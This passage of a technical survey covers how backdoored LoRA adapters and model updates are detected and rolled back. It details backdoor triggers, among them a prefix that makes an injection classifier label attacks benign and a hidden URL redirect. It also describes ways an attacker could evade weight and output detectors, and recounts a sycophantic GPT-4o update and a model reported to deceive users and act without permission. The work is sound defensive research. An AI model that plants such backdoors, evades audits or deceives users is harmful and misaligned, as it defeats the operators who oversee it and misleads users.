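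Judging new writes requires evidence about behaviour. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, propose that developers declare in advance which inputs an update should affect, and publish a hash of that declaration so they cannot revise it later. The operator then runs the old and new models on real requests and measures the *leakage*:

$$\lambda = P(\text{the decision changes} \mid \text{the input is outside the declared region})$$

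The test compares the two models' decisions and needs no correct answers. In Usama and Qadir's experiments, only about 7% to 36% of the decisions changed by narrow LoRA updates fell inside the declared region. Training the new model to match the old one's decisions on inputs outside that region reduced leakage enough to certify it below 5% with a few hundred to a few thousand requests. They did not test memory tables, where leakage might be lower because unrelated text mostly reads other rows.

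An update with low leakage can still be harmful. A false claim about a medicine would not count as leakage if the developer had declared an update about medicines. A backdoor could also go undetected. If its trigger appears in one request in a million, a test on 3,000 requests has about a 0.3% chance of including it, so a certificate that leakage is below 5% would be correct even though the update contained a backdoor.

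## Reading LoRA adapters for hidden behaviour

A test on real requests can easily miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. But the weights that produce the backdoor are present even when nobody types the trigger, so an auditor may be able to find it by reading them. An adapter looks like the best case for this approach because it keeps the whole update in one file. The auditor doesn't have to search the rest of the model for changes, and can undo the update by detaching the file.

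Studies from 2026 had conflicting results on how much an adapter file reveals. In one, a simple classifier separated clean from backdoored adapters without a mistake. In another, a method that had found most backdoors in fully retrained models found none in 48 adapters.

### Twenty numbers from one layer

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) expected a backdoor to concentrate an adapter's changes in fewer directions than ordinary training does, because it only has to link a trigger to a response. They measured this with *singular values*. An adapter of rank 16 has 16 of them, σ₁ to σ₁₆, sorted from largest to smallest, and each gives the strength of the change in one direction.

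They examined four matrices in one attention layer. The query and key matrices determine which earlier positions in the text the model reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what it carries over from them. For the change to each matrix, the method computes five statistics:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the overall size of the change (its Frobenius norm), $\sqrt{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$
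- the share of the strongest direction, $\sigma_1 / \sum_j \sigma_j$
- the entropy, $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$ with $p_j = \sigma_j / \sum_i \sigma_i$, which is highest when all directions are equally strong
- the kurtosis of the matrix's entries, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest

If all 16 directions are equally strong, the strongest has a share of 0.06 and the entropy is 2.77. If one direction is 15 times as strong as each of the others, its share is 0.5 and the entropy falls to 2.05.

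The resulting 20 numbers go into a logistic regression, which multiplies each by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the adapter is poisoned. The classifier was trained on 100 poisoned adapters and 400 clean ones, which had been made from eight ordinary datasets. Half of the poisoned adapters responded to the rare token "cf" and half to the phrase "Important update:", with the trigger in 1%, 3% or 5% of their training examples. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested the classifier on 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters. They did this for three model families, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and it classified every adapter correctly.

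No single statistic would have been enough for all three families. The overall size of the change was barely better than chance, with an average AUC of 0.57 to 0.61. Kurtosis reached 0.98 on Llama but only 0.79 on Gemma.

The perfect score comes from a narrow range of cases. The poisoned test adapters used the same two triggers as the training examples, and the clean ones came from four of the same eight datasets. The main experiments also placed the adapters at layer 21 and measured them there, so the location was known in advance. A combined score for the separation between clean and poisoned adapters was 0.79 at layer 21 but 0.07 at layer 9. Each model family needed its own classifier, because the statistics varied more between families than between clean and poisoned adapters. To use the method on a new base model, an operator would have to train or collect hundreds of labelled adapters,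 including poisoned ones.

The false alarm rate is also uncertain. There were no false alarms among 50 clean adapters, but the true rate could still be as high as 5.8% (at 95% confidence). Public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters, and a 1% rate would flag 1,000 of every 100,000 clean ones.

### A statistic that depends on the base model

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) compared weight scans with test prompts on the same adapters. The adapters turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a classifier for *prompt injections*, inputs meant to override an AI system's instructions. The backdoor made the classifier label an injection as benign if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which looks like a reference to an internet standards document. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones was enough to make the trigger work every time, while accuracy on ordinary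 prompts stayed at about 96%.

These adapters changed 196 matrices, including the feed-forward ones. Lelle measured the size of the change to each matrix, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and took the standard deviation across all of them:

$$s = \mathrm{std}_m\!\left(\frac{\lVert B_m A_m\rVert_F}{\sqrt{\text{rows}_m \times \text{columns}_m}}\right)$$

All 30 poisoned adapters scored higher than all four clean ones, but the margin was small. The lowest poisoned score was 1.062 × 10⁻⁴, and the highest clean score was 1.052 × 10⁻⁴.

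Most measures of how concentrated the singular values were did little better than chance, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64, although the entropy of the feed-forward changes reached an AUC of 0.92. Lelle concluded that a backdoor does not show up as a few dominant directions, which is close to the opposite of what Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found. Differences between the backdoors may explain part of the disagreement. No clean adapter learns a response such as "HACKED", whereas Lelle's backdoor produces the word "benign", which every clean adapter also learns to produce.

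Lelle's statistic did not carry over to other base models:

| Base model | Clean / poisoned adapters | AUC, spread of change sizes | AUC, average change size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 / 30 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 / 19 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 / 3 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

On the 7B model, the random seed used in training affected the score more than the poisoning did. The best of the 19 statistics Lelle tried there caught 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters without a false alarm. The right cut-off also depends on the adapter's rank. The cut-off that worked at rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

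A high score does not necessarily mean that the backdoor works, either. On the 1.5B model, an adapter trained with ten poisoned examples scored 1.113, although the trigger worked less than 2% of the time. Adapters trained with twenty scored lower, averaging 1.085, but the trigger worked about 70% of the time. The statistic may therefore reflect unusual training data, or some other difference between training runs, rather than the harmful behaviour.

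An operator who trains the adapters, as happens when a model keeps learning, has an advantage over someone who downloads one. The operator knows the rank and training settings, and can retrain an adapter from the same seed without a suspicious data source. Comparing the two adapters should remove much of the seed noise that made the scan fail on the 7B model, though Lelle did not test this.

Lelle also tested where the backdoor operated in one poisoned adapter on the 1.5B model, by replacing the outputs of one type of matrix, four layers at a time, with those from a clean adapter. Replacing the outputs of the feed-forward output matrix cut the backdoor's success rate from 73% to as little as 3%, while replacing those of the attention value matrix never brought it below 47%. Examining only attention matrices, as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did, could therefore miss the most important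 part of such a backdoor.

### Test prompts that resemble the trigger

In the behavioural test, Lelle put 21 short prefixes in front of known injections and counted how often the classifier labelled them benign. A poisoned adapter might respond strongly to one prefix or weakly to many, so Lelle measured both the average rate and the gap between the highest rate and the average.

The test caught all 30 poisoned adapters even without the exact trigger, because the prefixes included other RFC references and the model had learned to respond to "RFC" and a number in general. When Lelle removed every RFC prefix, the test caught 25 or 26, depending on the statistic. The cut-offs from the 1.5B model also worked in smaller tests on the 7B and Llama models, which makes this test more portable than the weight scan.

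It still depends on including a prefix that resembles the trigger, and which kind of resemblance matters is hard to predict. From the same training data, the Llama model learned to respond to "per" at the start of a prompt instead of "RFC". Lelle had included "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" as a meaningless control, but it set off the backdoor 85% to 90% of the time in two of the three poisoned Llama adapters.

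In another experiment, the trigger was "system override authorized by admin token A7X". Without a prefix similar to the trigger, the gap was 0.029 for a clean adapter and between 0.019 and 0.031 for three poisoned ones, so it could not distinguish poisoned adapters from the clean one. The average rate did slightly better, clearly exceeding the earlier cut-off for two of the three poisoned adapters.

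The test also requires the auditor to know what a harmful answer looks like. Lelle's classifier can give only two answers, and the auditor knows which one an attacker would want. With a general assistant, the auditor might not know which change in behaviour to count.

### Translating a weight change into words

Weight statistics can show that an adapter is unusual, but not what it does. Bulut (2026) also tried to recover the adapter's behaviour in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* A script turned each weight change into a one-page summary. An LLM then read the summary along with six example tasks and a *brief*, a few sentences describing what the update was supposed to change.

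Bulut trained versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small model, to write code for web requests. In the main backdoor, a project name such as "the Beech trial" in the prompt made the model change the request's destination, for example from `billing.northwind.test` to `billing.northwind.invalid`. Most tests used *full finetunes*, in which training changes all the weights of the model's layers (here, 100 million).

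To write the summary, the script compares parts of the weight change with each token's output vector and lists the closest matches in two tables of 40 rows each. An investigator can make the same comparison with Li's memory rows.

The *directions table* covers every layer. It takes the changes to the matrices that write to the model's internal state, namely the attention outputs and the feed-forward output. For each change, the script finds the 16 strongest directions and lists the tokens whose output vectors line up with them. (It also includes the 32 feed-forward neurons in each layer that changed most.)

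The *answer-token table* reads only the last feed-forward layer, whose output needs little further processing before the model chooses a token. The script takes each of the 115 different tokens in the example answers, passes its vector x through that layer before and after the update, and scores the difference:

$$\text{scores}(x) = U\,\big[\,g \odot (f_{\text{new}}(x) - f_{\text{old}}(x))\,\big]$$

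Here f is the layer, U contains the output vectors of all tokens, and g is a fixed rescaling. Each row of the table lists the five tokens that the update raises most. For one backdoored model, the row for "test" listed five forms of "invalid". None of the 22 clean finetunes Bulut used for comparison had "invalid" in that row. Since the web addresses in the example tasks end in ".test", a reader can infer that the update replaces that ending with ".invalid".

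The LLM caught 40 of the 47 backdoored full finetunes and each time correctly explained what the update had changed. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). The LLM flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, but it flagged 41 when Bulut removed the same number of other rows instead. The page therefore provided the evidence for the verdicts. It can't show the trigger, because the script analyzes single tokens outside any prompt.

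Much of the success came from the page rather than the LLM. A short script that looked for new words in web addresses also flagged 40 of the 47, but it wrongly flagged 26 of the 320 clean finetunes, more than the LLM did. In a broader comparison that included other briefs, Bulut found no statistically significant difference between the script and the LLM.

### One change under different briefs

A redirect can be legitimate, for example when a company moves its services to a new domain and asks a supplier to update its coding model to match. The resulting weights could be identical to those of a backdoored model, so no statistic computed from the weights alone can separate the two cases, and the auditor also needs to know what the company asked for.

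Bulut had the LLM review the same 47 backdoored finetunes under three briefs:

| What the brief allowed | Finetunes flagged |
|---|---|
| No change of destination | 40 of 47 |
| A redirect to `.invalid` | 1 of 47 |
| A redirect to a different domain | 42 of 47 |

The LLM also flagged none of 16 finetunes with a harmless hidden rule, such as renaming a variable when the trigger appeared. According to Bulut, tests of earlier detectors did not seem to include clean models with a harmless rule as narrow as a backdoor. A detector that scores well in such tests might treat any narrow rule as an attack.

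A brief can also make the reviewer's task easier. Bulut's standard brief specified that the update should not change where requests go, which pointed the LLM towards the main backdoor. But if the author makes a brief too broad, a harmful change can fall within it, as with the declared regions in Usama and Qadir's leakage test. In a model that keeps learning, someone would also have to write a brief for every update or every source of data.

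### Adapters that changed only attention

Bulut then planted the same redirect in 48 LoRA adapters, and the LLM flagged none of them from the weight summary. Some of the adapters had rank 8 and changed the query, key, value and output matrices in every layer, and the rest had rank 16 and changed only the query and value matrices.

Neither configuration changed a feed-forward layer, so f_new was the same as f_old in the formula for the answer-token table. Every score was therefore zero, and the table was empty. In the full finetunes, the redirect had been clearest in this table.

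The directions table still had entries, but a form of "invalid" appeared on only 7 of the 48 pages, all from the rank-8 adapters. Adapters of these ranks can change each matrix the table covers in at most 16 directions, so the table's 16 directions include the whole change. Incomplete coverage therefore does not explain why the word was missing from the other 41 pages. In three full finetunes that Bulut checked, 16 directions typically covered only 15% to 19% of the change to a layer's feed-forward output.

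A more likely reason is that later layers process whatever an attention layer adds before the model outputs a word. The addition can lead the model to output "invalid" without resembling that word's output vector, a problem that also made Li's optimised memory rows hard to interpret. The table also leaves out changes to the query and key matrices, since these affect where the model attends rather than what it writes. A backdoor that works by shifting attention to a different part of the prompt might not appear in the table at all.

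In this experiment, the adapters were harder to read than the full finetunes. They confined the change to known matrices, but the script couldn't translate the effects of those matrices into words. The full finetunes changed far more parameters, including some in a layer that the script could translate. Bulut limits this result to one page design and two adapter configurations, and does not conclude that adapters are unreadable. An adapter that changes feed-forward layers, like Lelle's, would put entries in the second table, although Bulut did not test one.

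Changes to attention weights can also reveal a backdoor's response directly. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the strongest direction in the change to the attention output matrix of their Llama adapters and listed the 20 tokens it matched best. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the first form of "HACK" in the list ranked about fifth on average. At 3% it ranked about tenth, and at 1% it was usually missing. Their adapters changed only one late layer, which may have forced more of the response into the place they examined, while Bulut's changed all 18 layers.

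### Comparing outputs on six ordinary tasks

Bulut's alternative, which takes less compute, found most of the backdoored adapters without using the trigger. It runs the original and updated models on the six example tasks with the correct answers filled in. At every position in an answer, a script compares the two models' probabilities for the next token. It keeps any token that the update makes at least twice as likely at the same answer token in at least three tasks. The LLM then reads a page listing these tokens, with the same instructions as before.

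| What the LLM read | Backdoored full finetunes flagged | Clean full finetunes flagged | Backdoored adapters flagged | Clean adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight summary | 40 of 47 | 0 of 80 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Output comparison | 46 of 47 | 0 of 80 | 41 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The comparison works because the backdoor affects the model slightly even without its trigger. Suppose the original model gives "invalid" a probability of 0.01% at the end of a web address, and the updated model gives it 0.05%. Both would still write "test", so an ordinary test would find nothing wrong, but the comparison would show the fivefold increase. Usama and Qadir's leakage test, which compares only final decisions, would also miss it.

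The LLM did better on adapters than a simple rule. It flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters and one clean adapter, while a script that applied a cut-off to the top row of the comparison page flagged 25 backdoored adapters and no clean ones.

The example tasks have to be ones where the hidden rule can affect the answers. All six involved web requests, and all the answers contained addresses ending in ".test". If the tasks had been about sorting lists, the comparison might have revealed nothing about a redirect. The auditor also needs the original model. Its outputs are easy to get with an adapter, because the auditor can detach the adapter and run the tasks again. Bulut also used 31 clean finetunes to identify changes that ordinary training causes.

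A trusted comparison also helped in Bulut's earlier pilot, where an LLM wrote its own code to analyse the weights. Given a backdoored finetune and a clean one, it picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it judged one model at a time, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored finetunes. It often found the changed output, but wouldn't call the model backdoored unless it also found the trigger.

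Auditors can also combine the two kinds of evidence. Bulut describes a scanner from the security company CrowdStrike that first looks for suspicious words in the directions a LoRA update writes. It then searches for a trigger in the models it flags, using their next-token probabilities.

### Using an adapter as a probe

In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) used adapters to examine complete image classifiers that someone else had trained, rather than auditing the adapters themselves. A backdoor in such a classifier makes it assign any image containing the trigger to one target class, such as "cat".

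For each class c, the auditor trains a small adapter that pushes the model towards that class. The auditor then compares the resulting change, ΔW_c, with the frozen weights W:

$$\text{energy}_c = \frac{\lVert \Delta W_c\rVert}{\lVert W\rVert}, \qquad \text{alignment}_c = \cos(W, \Delta W_c), \qquad \text{score}_c = z(\text{alignment}_c) - z(\text{energy}_c)$$

The z values measure how far each class lies from the median class. If the model already contains a shortcut to the target class, the adapter should need only a small change, in a direction that the existing weights support. The target should therefore have the highest score.

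In models where the attacker had poisoned 20% of the training data, the method ranked the target class first 86.7% of the time, compared with 67.2% using alignment alone and 73.3% using energy alone. The method needs a small set of clean images, but no poisoned examples or knowledge of the trigger. PEFTGuard, an earlier detector that inspects adapters directly, instead learns from adapters labelled as clean or backdoored. Arazzi and Nocera report that its benchmark contains 13,000 adapters.

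The full procedure runs the test twice, once with real images and once with synthetic ones, and raises an alarm if the results agree. It raised false alarms on 12 of 48 clean models, mostly on datasets with ten classes, where two results are more likely to agree by chance. If the results disagree, the procedure keeps several candidate classes. On one dataset, these included the target for 96% of models at a poisoning rate of 20%, but for only 42% at 1%. For three of four model designs, neither version of the test ranked the target first when the attack left the poisoned images correctly labelled.

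Applying this to a language model would require a list of behaviours to test. An image classifier with ten classes has only ten possible targets, whereas nobody can list every harmful thing a language model might learn to write.

### Unfamiliar backdoors and informed attackers

Bulut designed the weight summary around the `.invalid` redirect, and its performance fell as the backdoors became less similar:

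| Hidden change in a full finetune | Flagged from the weight summary |
|---|---|
| Redirect to `.invalid` | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to `.localhost` | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| An extra request to a telemetry host | 6 of 15 |
| Two harmful changes proposed by another LLM | 2 of 16 |
| One character of the address changed | 0 of 12 |

Detection also became less reliable when poisoned examples were rarer. The LLM flagged 15 of 16 finetunes of the main kind when 22% of the training examples were poisoned, but only 11 of 16 when 4% were. Bulut did not test rates below 4%, but Lelle's adapters on the 7B model learned a fairly reliable backdoor when 2.7% of the data (15 examples) was poisoned.

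The language models in these studies had between 270 million and 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models in wide use. Lelle's weight statistic failed on the largest model. With Bulut's summary, the LLM flagged all nine backdoored finetunes and none of the 27 clean ones, but this was a small test on a model with a billion parameters. The studies tested each adapter on its own, so they don't show whether two adapters that pass separately would still behave well together.

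None of the three language-model studies tested an attacker who knew the detection method and tried to evade it. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues suggest that such an attacker could train an adapter to spread its change over more directions. An attacker might evade the output comparison by training the updated model to match the original's probabilities whenever the trigger is absent, which would remove the small differences that the method relies on. Such evasion would probably be harder in a model that learns from its users, because someone who can only slip poisoned documents into an operator's training data has less control over the weights than someone who trains and publishes the adapter.

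Arazzi and Nocera did test informed attackers, though only on image classifiers. They trained backdoored models with a penalty that made the models' internal geometry more like that of clean models. This weakened detection, but they could not produce a backdoor that was both invisible to their method and impossible to remove. The hardest case was a faint trigger spread across the whole image. During removal, its success rate swung between 0% and 100% from one pass through the training data to the next, so the repair depended on saving the model when the rate was low.

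## What rolling back an adapter or a model version restores

If an operator suspects that an adapter is harmful, they can detach it without first working out which of its directions cause the harm. This returns the model to its state before the adapter was added. How much that helps depends on what the operator kept and on what other training has since built on the adapter.

### Detaching an adapter from a frozen base

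Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, calls this arrangement *reversible behavioural learning*. The model's parameters have two parts, a core θ that stays frozen and a detachable part φ, such as a LoRA adapter, that does all the learning. Rollback consists of an *unload* operation:

$$K(\theta, \varphi) = (\theta, \varnothing)$$

Training never changed θ, so unloading φ returns the original model exactly.

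To measure how much of the original behaviour a rollback recovers, Konduru compares the models' output probabilities on a fixed set of prompts. If f₀ is the original model, f_adapt the adapted one and f_rec the model after rollback, the *recoverability factor* is

$$RF = 1 - \frac{D_{KL}(f_0 \,\|\, f_{rec})}{D_{KL}(f_0 \,\|\, f_{adapt})}$$

A factor of 1 means that the rolled-back model behaves like the original, and 0 means that the rollback achieved nothing. In Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, unloading the detachable part brought the KL divergence below 10⁻⁶, which gives a factor of 1. When Konduru changed the core weights directly, the factor was 0. The smallest change left a divergence of 0.169 in the smaller model and 0.355 in the larger one, and the largest change left 14.7 and 15.6.

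This comparison is unfair to dense weights because Konduru mostly did not restore the dense models from their original checkpoint. Their divergence was therefore the same after the "reset" as before it. A careful operator would have kept the checkpoint. Konduru's proof that unloading an adapter leaves no divergence requires only that the restored parameters be identical to the original ones, so it also applies to a dense model restored from a saved copy. The adapter method keeps such a copy automatically, as the frozen core.

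Two of Konduru's tables also conflict. One gives dense weights a recoverability of 0, and the other gives 30% and 40% for the same two model sizes. In a test of partial removal, one value of the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 9.63, although the measure cannot exceed 0.69. The result for complete removal doesn't depend on these figures because it follows from the design, but the figures are a poor guide to how well a dense model could recover without a checkpoint.

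Storing many versions of a model takes less space with adapters. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters takes 3 GB, so a hundred full versions take 300 GB. A hundred 20 MB adapters take 2 GB, plus 3 GB for the base model they share.

Detaching an adapter can also bring a fault back. *BLADE* (2026) trains LoRA adapters to make a model forget chosen text, until the model's predictions on that text are close to random. Disabling the adapters leaves the original model intact, which the paper counts as a benefit because it simplifies rollback and debugging. But the original model still contains the text, so an operator who detaches every adapter in response to an unrelated fault will also make the model able to produce the forgotten material again. The operator therefore needs to know whether each adapter adds something to the model or suppresses something in it.

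### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

In a well-documented full rollback on a very large scale, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI attributes the time to keeping the service stable. Storing the update in an adapter would probably not have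 made the rollback much faster, because OpenAI already had a good earlier version and only had to deploy it.

OpenAI found it harder to establish the cause. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. The later account describes several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI suspected that together they had made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

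If the fault comes from a combination of ingredients, testing them separately won't find it. Including or leaving out each of three ingredients gives eight combinations, and ten ingredients give 1,024. Each combination would need its own training run. Full rollback doesn't require finding the cause, because it removes all the ingredients at once, including any that were harmless and useful. In this case, rolling back also lost whatever the fresher data had improved.

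The tests before launch had looked good. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI judged that trial partly by thumbs-up ratings, which the new training had also rewarded, so the trial was unlikely to expose a model that had learned to please people too much. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company gave the trial more weight and launched the update.

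Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model had become more prone to deceiving users about what it had done and to going ahead without their permission. Since the tests caught this before release, there was no public version to roll back.

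### A rollback in 2026 that left the weights alone

In March and April 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of them to the model's weights:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. It reversed this on 7 April.
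- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. It fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short. It removed this on 20 April.

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problem at first, and two unrelated experiments helped hide the bug, which took more than a week to find. The investigators identified the harmful prompt instruction by removing lines from the prompt and running a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic then removed the instruction.

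Removing one line at a time worked because the lines were separate and the company could test each version without training anything. An operator with several adapters could test them the same way. Lines can interact, though, and Anthropic says this one did its damage in combination with other prompt changes. The episode also shows that an audit of stored parameters can't find a fault in the prompt. Comparing the weights before and after the decline would have revealed nothing, and rolling them back would not have helped.

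### What to record about each adapter

An adapter file contains matrices and little else that an investigator can use. To roll back reliably, the operator also needs a record of how the adapter came about and where it went. For the third adapter in a series, the record might look like this:

| Item | Example | Use during a rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Base model version | Cryptographic hash of the base weights, and their number format | Attach the adapter to the right weights |
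| Parent adapters | Adapters 1 and 2, in order, with their scaling factors | Find every adapter that depends on a bad one |
| Training data and settings | Document identifiers, their order, random seed, learning rate | Retrain without the harmful data |
| Evaluation results | Scores for the base with adapters 1, 2 and 3 attached | Check what the rollback restored |
| Deployment | Servers, dates, system prompt, datasets containing the model's outputs | Trace effects outside the model |

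The base version matters because an adapter holds only a change to the base model's weights. The same matrices BA can be added to any W of the right shape, so software may attach an adapter to an updated base without reporting an error. But BA was trained to work with the old W, so the earlier test results are not reliable evidence of how the new combination will behave. The Claude Code episode is a reason to record the system prompt and settings as well.

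Evaluation results are most useful if the operator keeps them for each prompt. Konduru proposes measuring the remaining divergence on each prompt after a rollback, because an average can hide a fault that affects only a few prompts. If 999 prompts match the original and one has a KL divergence of 5, the average is only 0.005. After an exact rollback every prompt should match, so one mismatch suggests that a server still has the old adapter attached or that a setting has changed.

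### A harmful adapter in the middle of a chain

A model that learns continually may accumulate adapters, each trained with the earlier ones attached. Suppose an assistant has three:

1. Adapter 1 teaches it to answer questions about medicines.
2. Adapter 2 learns from user ratings. Users dislike warnings, so the assistant now gives fewer of them.
3. Adapter 3 learns from new, accurate guidance on painkillers, in which 73% of the answers include a warning.

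Let the chance of a warning be σ(s), where σ is the function the Engram gate uses and s is a score that each adapter can raise or lower. With adapter 1 alone, s is 2, so the assistant gives a warning 88% of the time. Adapter 2 lowers the score by 3 for all medicines, to −1. Matching the new guidance requires a score of 1, so adapter 3 raises the score for painkillers by 2. For simplicity, suppose adapter 3 doesn't affect answers about antibiotics.

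| Adapters attached | Warnings about painkillers | Warnings about antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 and 2 | 27% | 27% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 73% | 27% |
| 1 and 3 | 98% | 88% |
| 1 and a retrained 3 | 73% | 88% |

Detaching adapter 2 repairs the answers about antibiotics, but the assistant now gives a warning in nearly every answer about painkillers. Adapter 3 was trained with adapter 2 attached, so part of what it learned was a correction for adapter 2, and that correction remains after adapter 2 is detached. If adapter 2 had never existed, adapter 3 would have lowered the score by 1 instead of raising it by 2.

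In a real model the scores would not simply add up. Adapters usually change many layers, so removing adapter 2 also changes the internal states that adapter 3 receives. The result might be better or worse than in the example, so the operator would have to test it as a new model. Konduru did not test chains or several adapters at once.

Some rollbacks in a chain are still exact. If each adapter stayed frozen after its training, the operator can return to the base, to adapter 1, or to adapters 1 and 2 together, because each of these models existed before. Removing only adapter 2 would leave adapters 1 and 3, a combination that never existed. The safest quick response is therefore to detach adapters 2 and 3, temporarily losing the new guidance, and then retrain adapter 3 on top of adapter 1.

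Adapter 2 may also have learned useful things from other ratings. To keep them, the operator could retrain it without the harmful examples and then retrain adapter 3 on the result. Abdullah X compared leaving the removed examples' places in their batches empty with regrouping the remaining examples into new batches. The two methods produced different parameters from the same remaining examples, because the batches and the number of training steps can differ. Either result may be acceptable, but an operator who wants to verify the retrained adapter bit by bit has to specify in advance which one it should match.

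Training every adapter directly on the base, with no others attached, avoids the dependence, so removing one leaves the others exactly as they would have been without it. But because the adapters were not trained together, attaching two at once can have effects that neither had alone. Luo and colleagues' editing method largely avoids such combinations by selecting one adapter for each input, but later learning then cannot build on earlier learning.

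### Merging removes the boundary

Running an adapter separately takes some extra computation, so developers often merge it into the base by calculating

$$W' = W + BA$$

and saving W′ as an ordinary weight matrix. The merged model is as fast as the original. If the developer then discards W and the adapter, W′ contains no mark of where one ends and the other begins.

An operator who still has the exact base model can restore it after a merge. One who has only the merged weights and the adapter can subtract the adapter's update, BA, but rounding may prevent an exact result. Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose values between 1 and 2 are about 0.0078 apart. If a weight is 1 and the adapter adds 0.003, the sum rounds back to 1. Subtracting 0.003 later gives 0.997, which rounds to about 0.996, so the subtraction introduces an error into a weight that the merge had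 not changed.

A second merge causes a more serious loss. Subtracting the base from the final weights gives

$$W'' - W = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$$

and infinitely many pairs of adapters have this sum, just as 5 could be 2 + 3 or 7 − 2. Without a copy of at least one adapter, the operator cannot tell what each contributed. If someone trains the merged model further, the difference also includes that training. The operator then faces the same problem as with any dense model.

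Merging an adapter doesn't prevent rollback if the developer merges it into a copy of the base model. *MLUBench* (2026), a benchmark for repeated unlearning in models that handle both images and text, describes a system that copies the whole base, merges the adapter it needs into the copy, and caches the result so that it doesn't have to merge again for each request. Inputs that need no adapter go to the unchanged base. This requires storing a second full model.

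Being able to remove an adapter may be undesirable when the adapter suppresses dangerous or private material. If a developer publishes the base model and the adapter as separate files, any user can leave the adapter out. Merging them before release makes this harder, though the developer should keep the separate files privately in case the adapter turns out to be faulty.

### Dividing the training data in advance

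Detaching an adapter removes everything it learned. The goal of *exact unlearning* is to delete only chosen examples and still match a model retrained without them. One approach divides the data before training so that each example can affect only a small part of the system.

The best-known early method is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021. The developer splits the data into *shards* and trains a separate model on each. The system answers a question by combining the models' predictions, for instance by a vote. Each shard is divided into *slices*, which the model learns in order, and the developer saves a checkpoint after each slice. To delete an example, the developer returns that shard's model to the checkpoint before the example's slice and retrains from there without it. The other models need no change because they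 were not trained on the example.

With 20 equal shards, one deletion requires retraining on at most 5% of the data. The saving shrinks as the deletions accumulate. If m examples are spread at random over S shards, the expected share of shards that need retraining is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^m$$

With 20 shards, 20 random deletions reach 64% of the shards on average, and 100 deletions reach 99.4%. For the same 20 deletions, replaying a single training run would repeat about 95% of it. Neither sharding nor replay saves much work when a request covers many scattered examples. When Abdullah X removed a random 5% of the examples (1,013) from the training of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the replay took 3,136 seconds, against 3,183 for the original run. Deleting that many examples would almost certainly have reached all 20 shards as well.

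SISA deletes examples, so an operator who wants to remove a false claim has to find every document that contains it. Twenty such documents scattered at random would also reach about 64% of the shards, by the same formula. Grouping documents by source would keep a single poisoned source within one shard and limit it to one of 20 votes, although an attacker who controls several sources could get more.

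Sharding reduces accuracy because each model learns from only a fraction of the data and may miss patterns that appear only across shards. It also takes more computation to answer each question, and running 20 full language models would be impractical for most operators. Recent methods therefore share one pretrained model and divide only the small parts that learn from private data. These methods rely on the assumption that nobody will ask to delete pretraining data. One of them, LMEraser, gives each portion of the private data its own trainable prompt.

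*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes another method, called S³T, which trains small additions to successive layers of the model. Within each shard, the addition to the top layer learns from slice 1, the next one down learns from slices 1 and 2, and so on, while the others stay fixed. To delete something from slice 3, the operator switches off the third addition and all those trained after it. The first two never learned from slice 3, so they can stay on. The deletion takes effect without retraining or a change of checkpoint, but the model loses everything that the inactive additions had learned.

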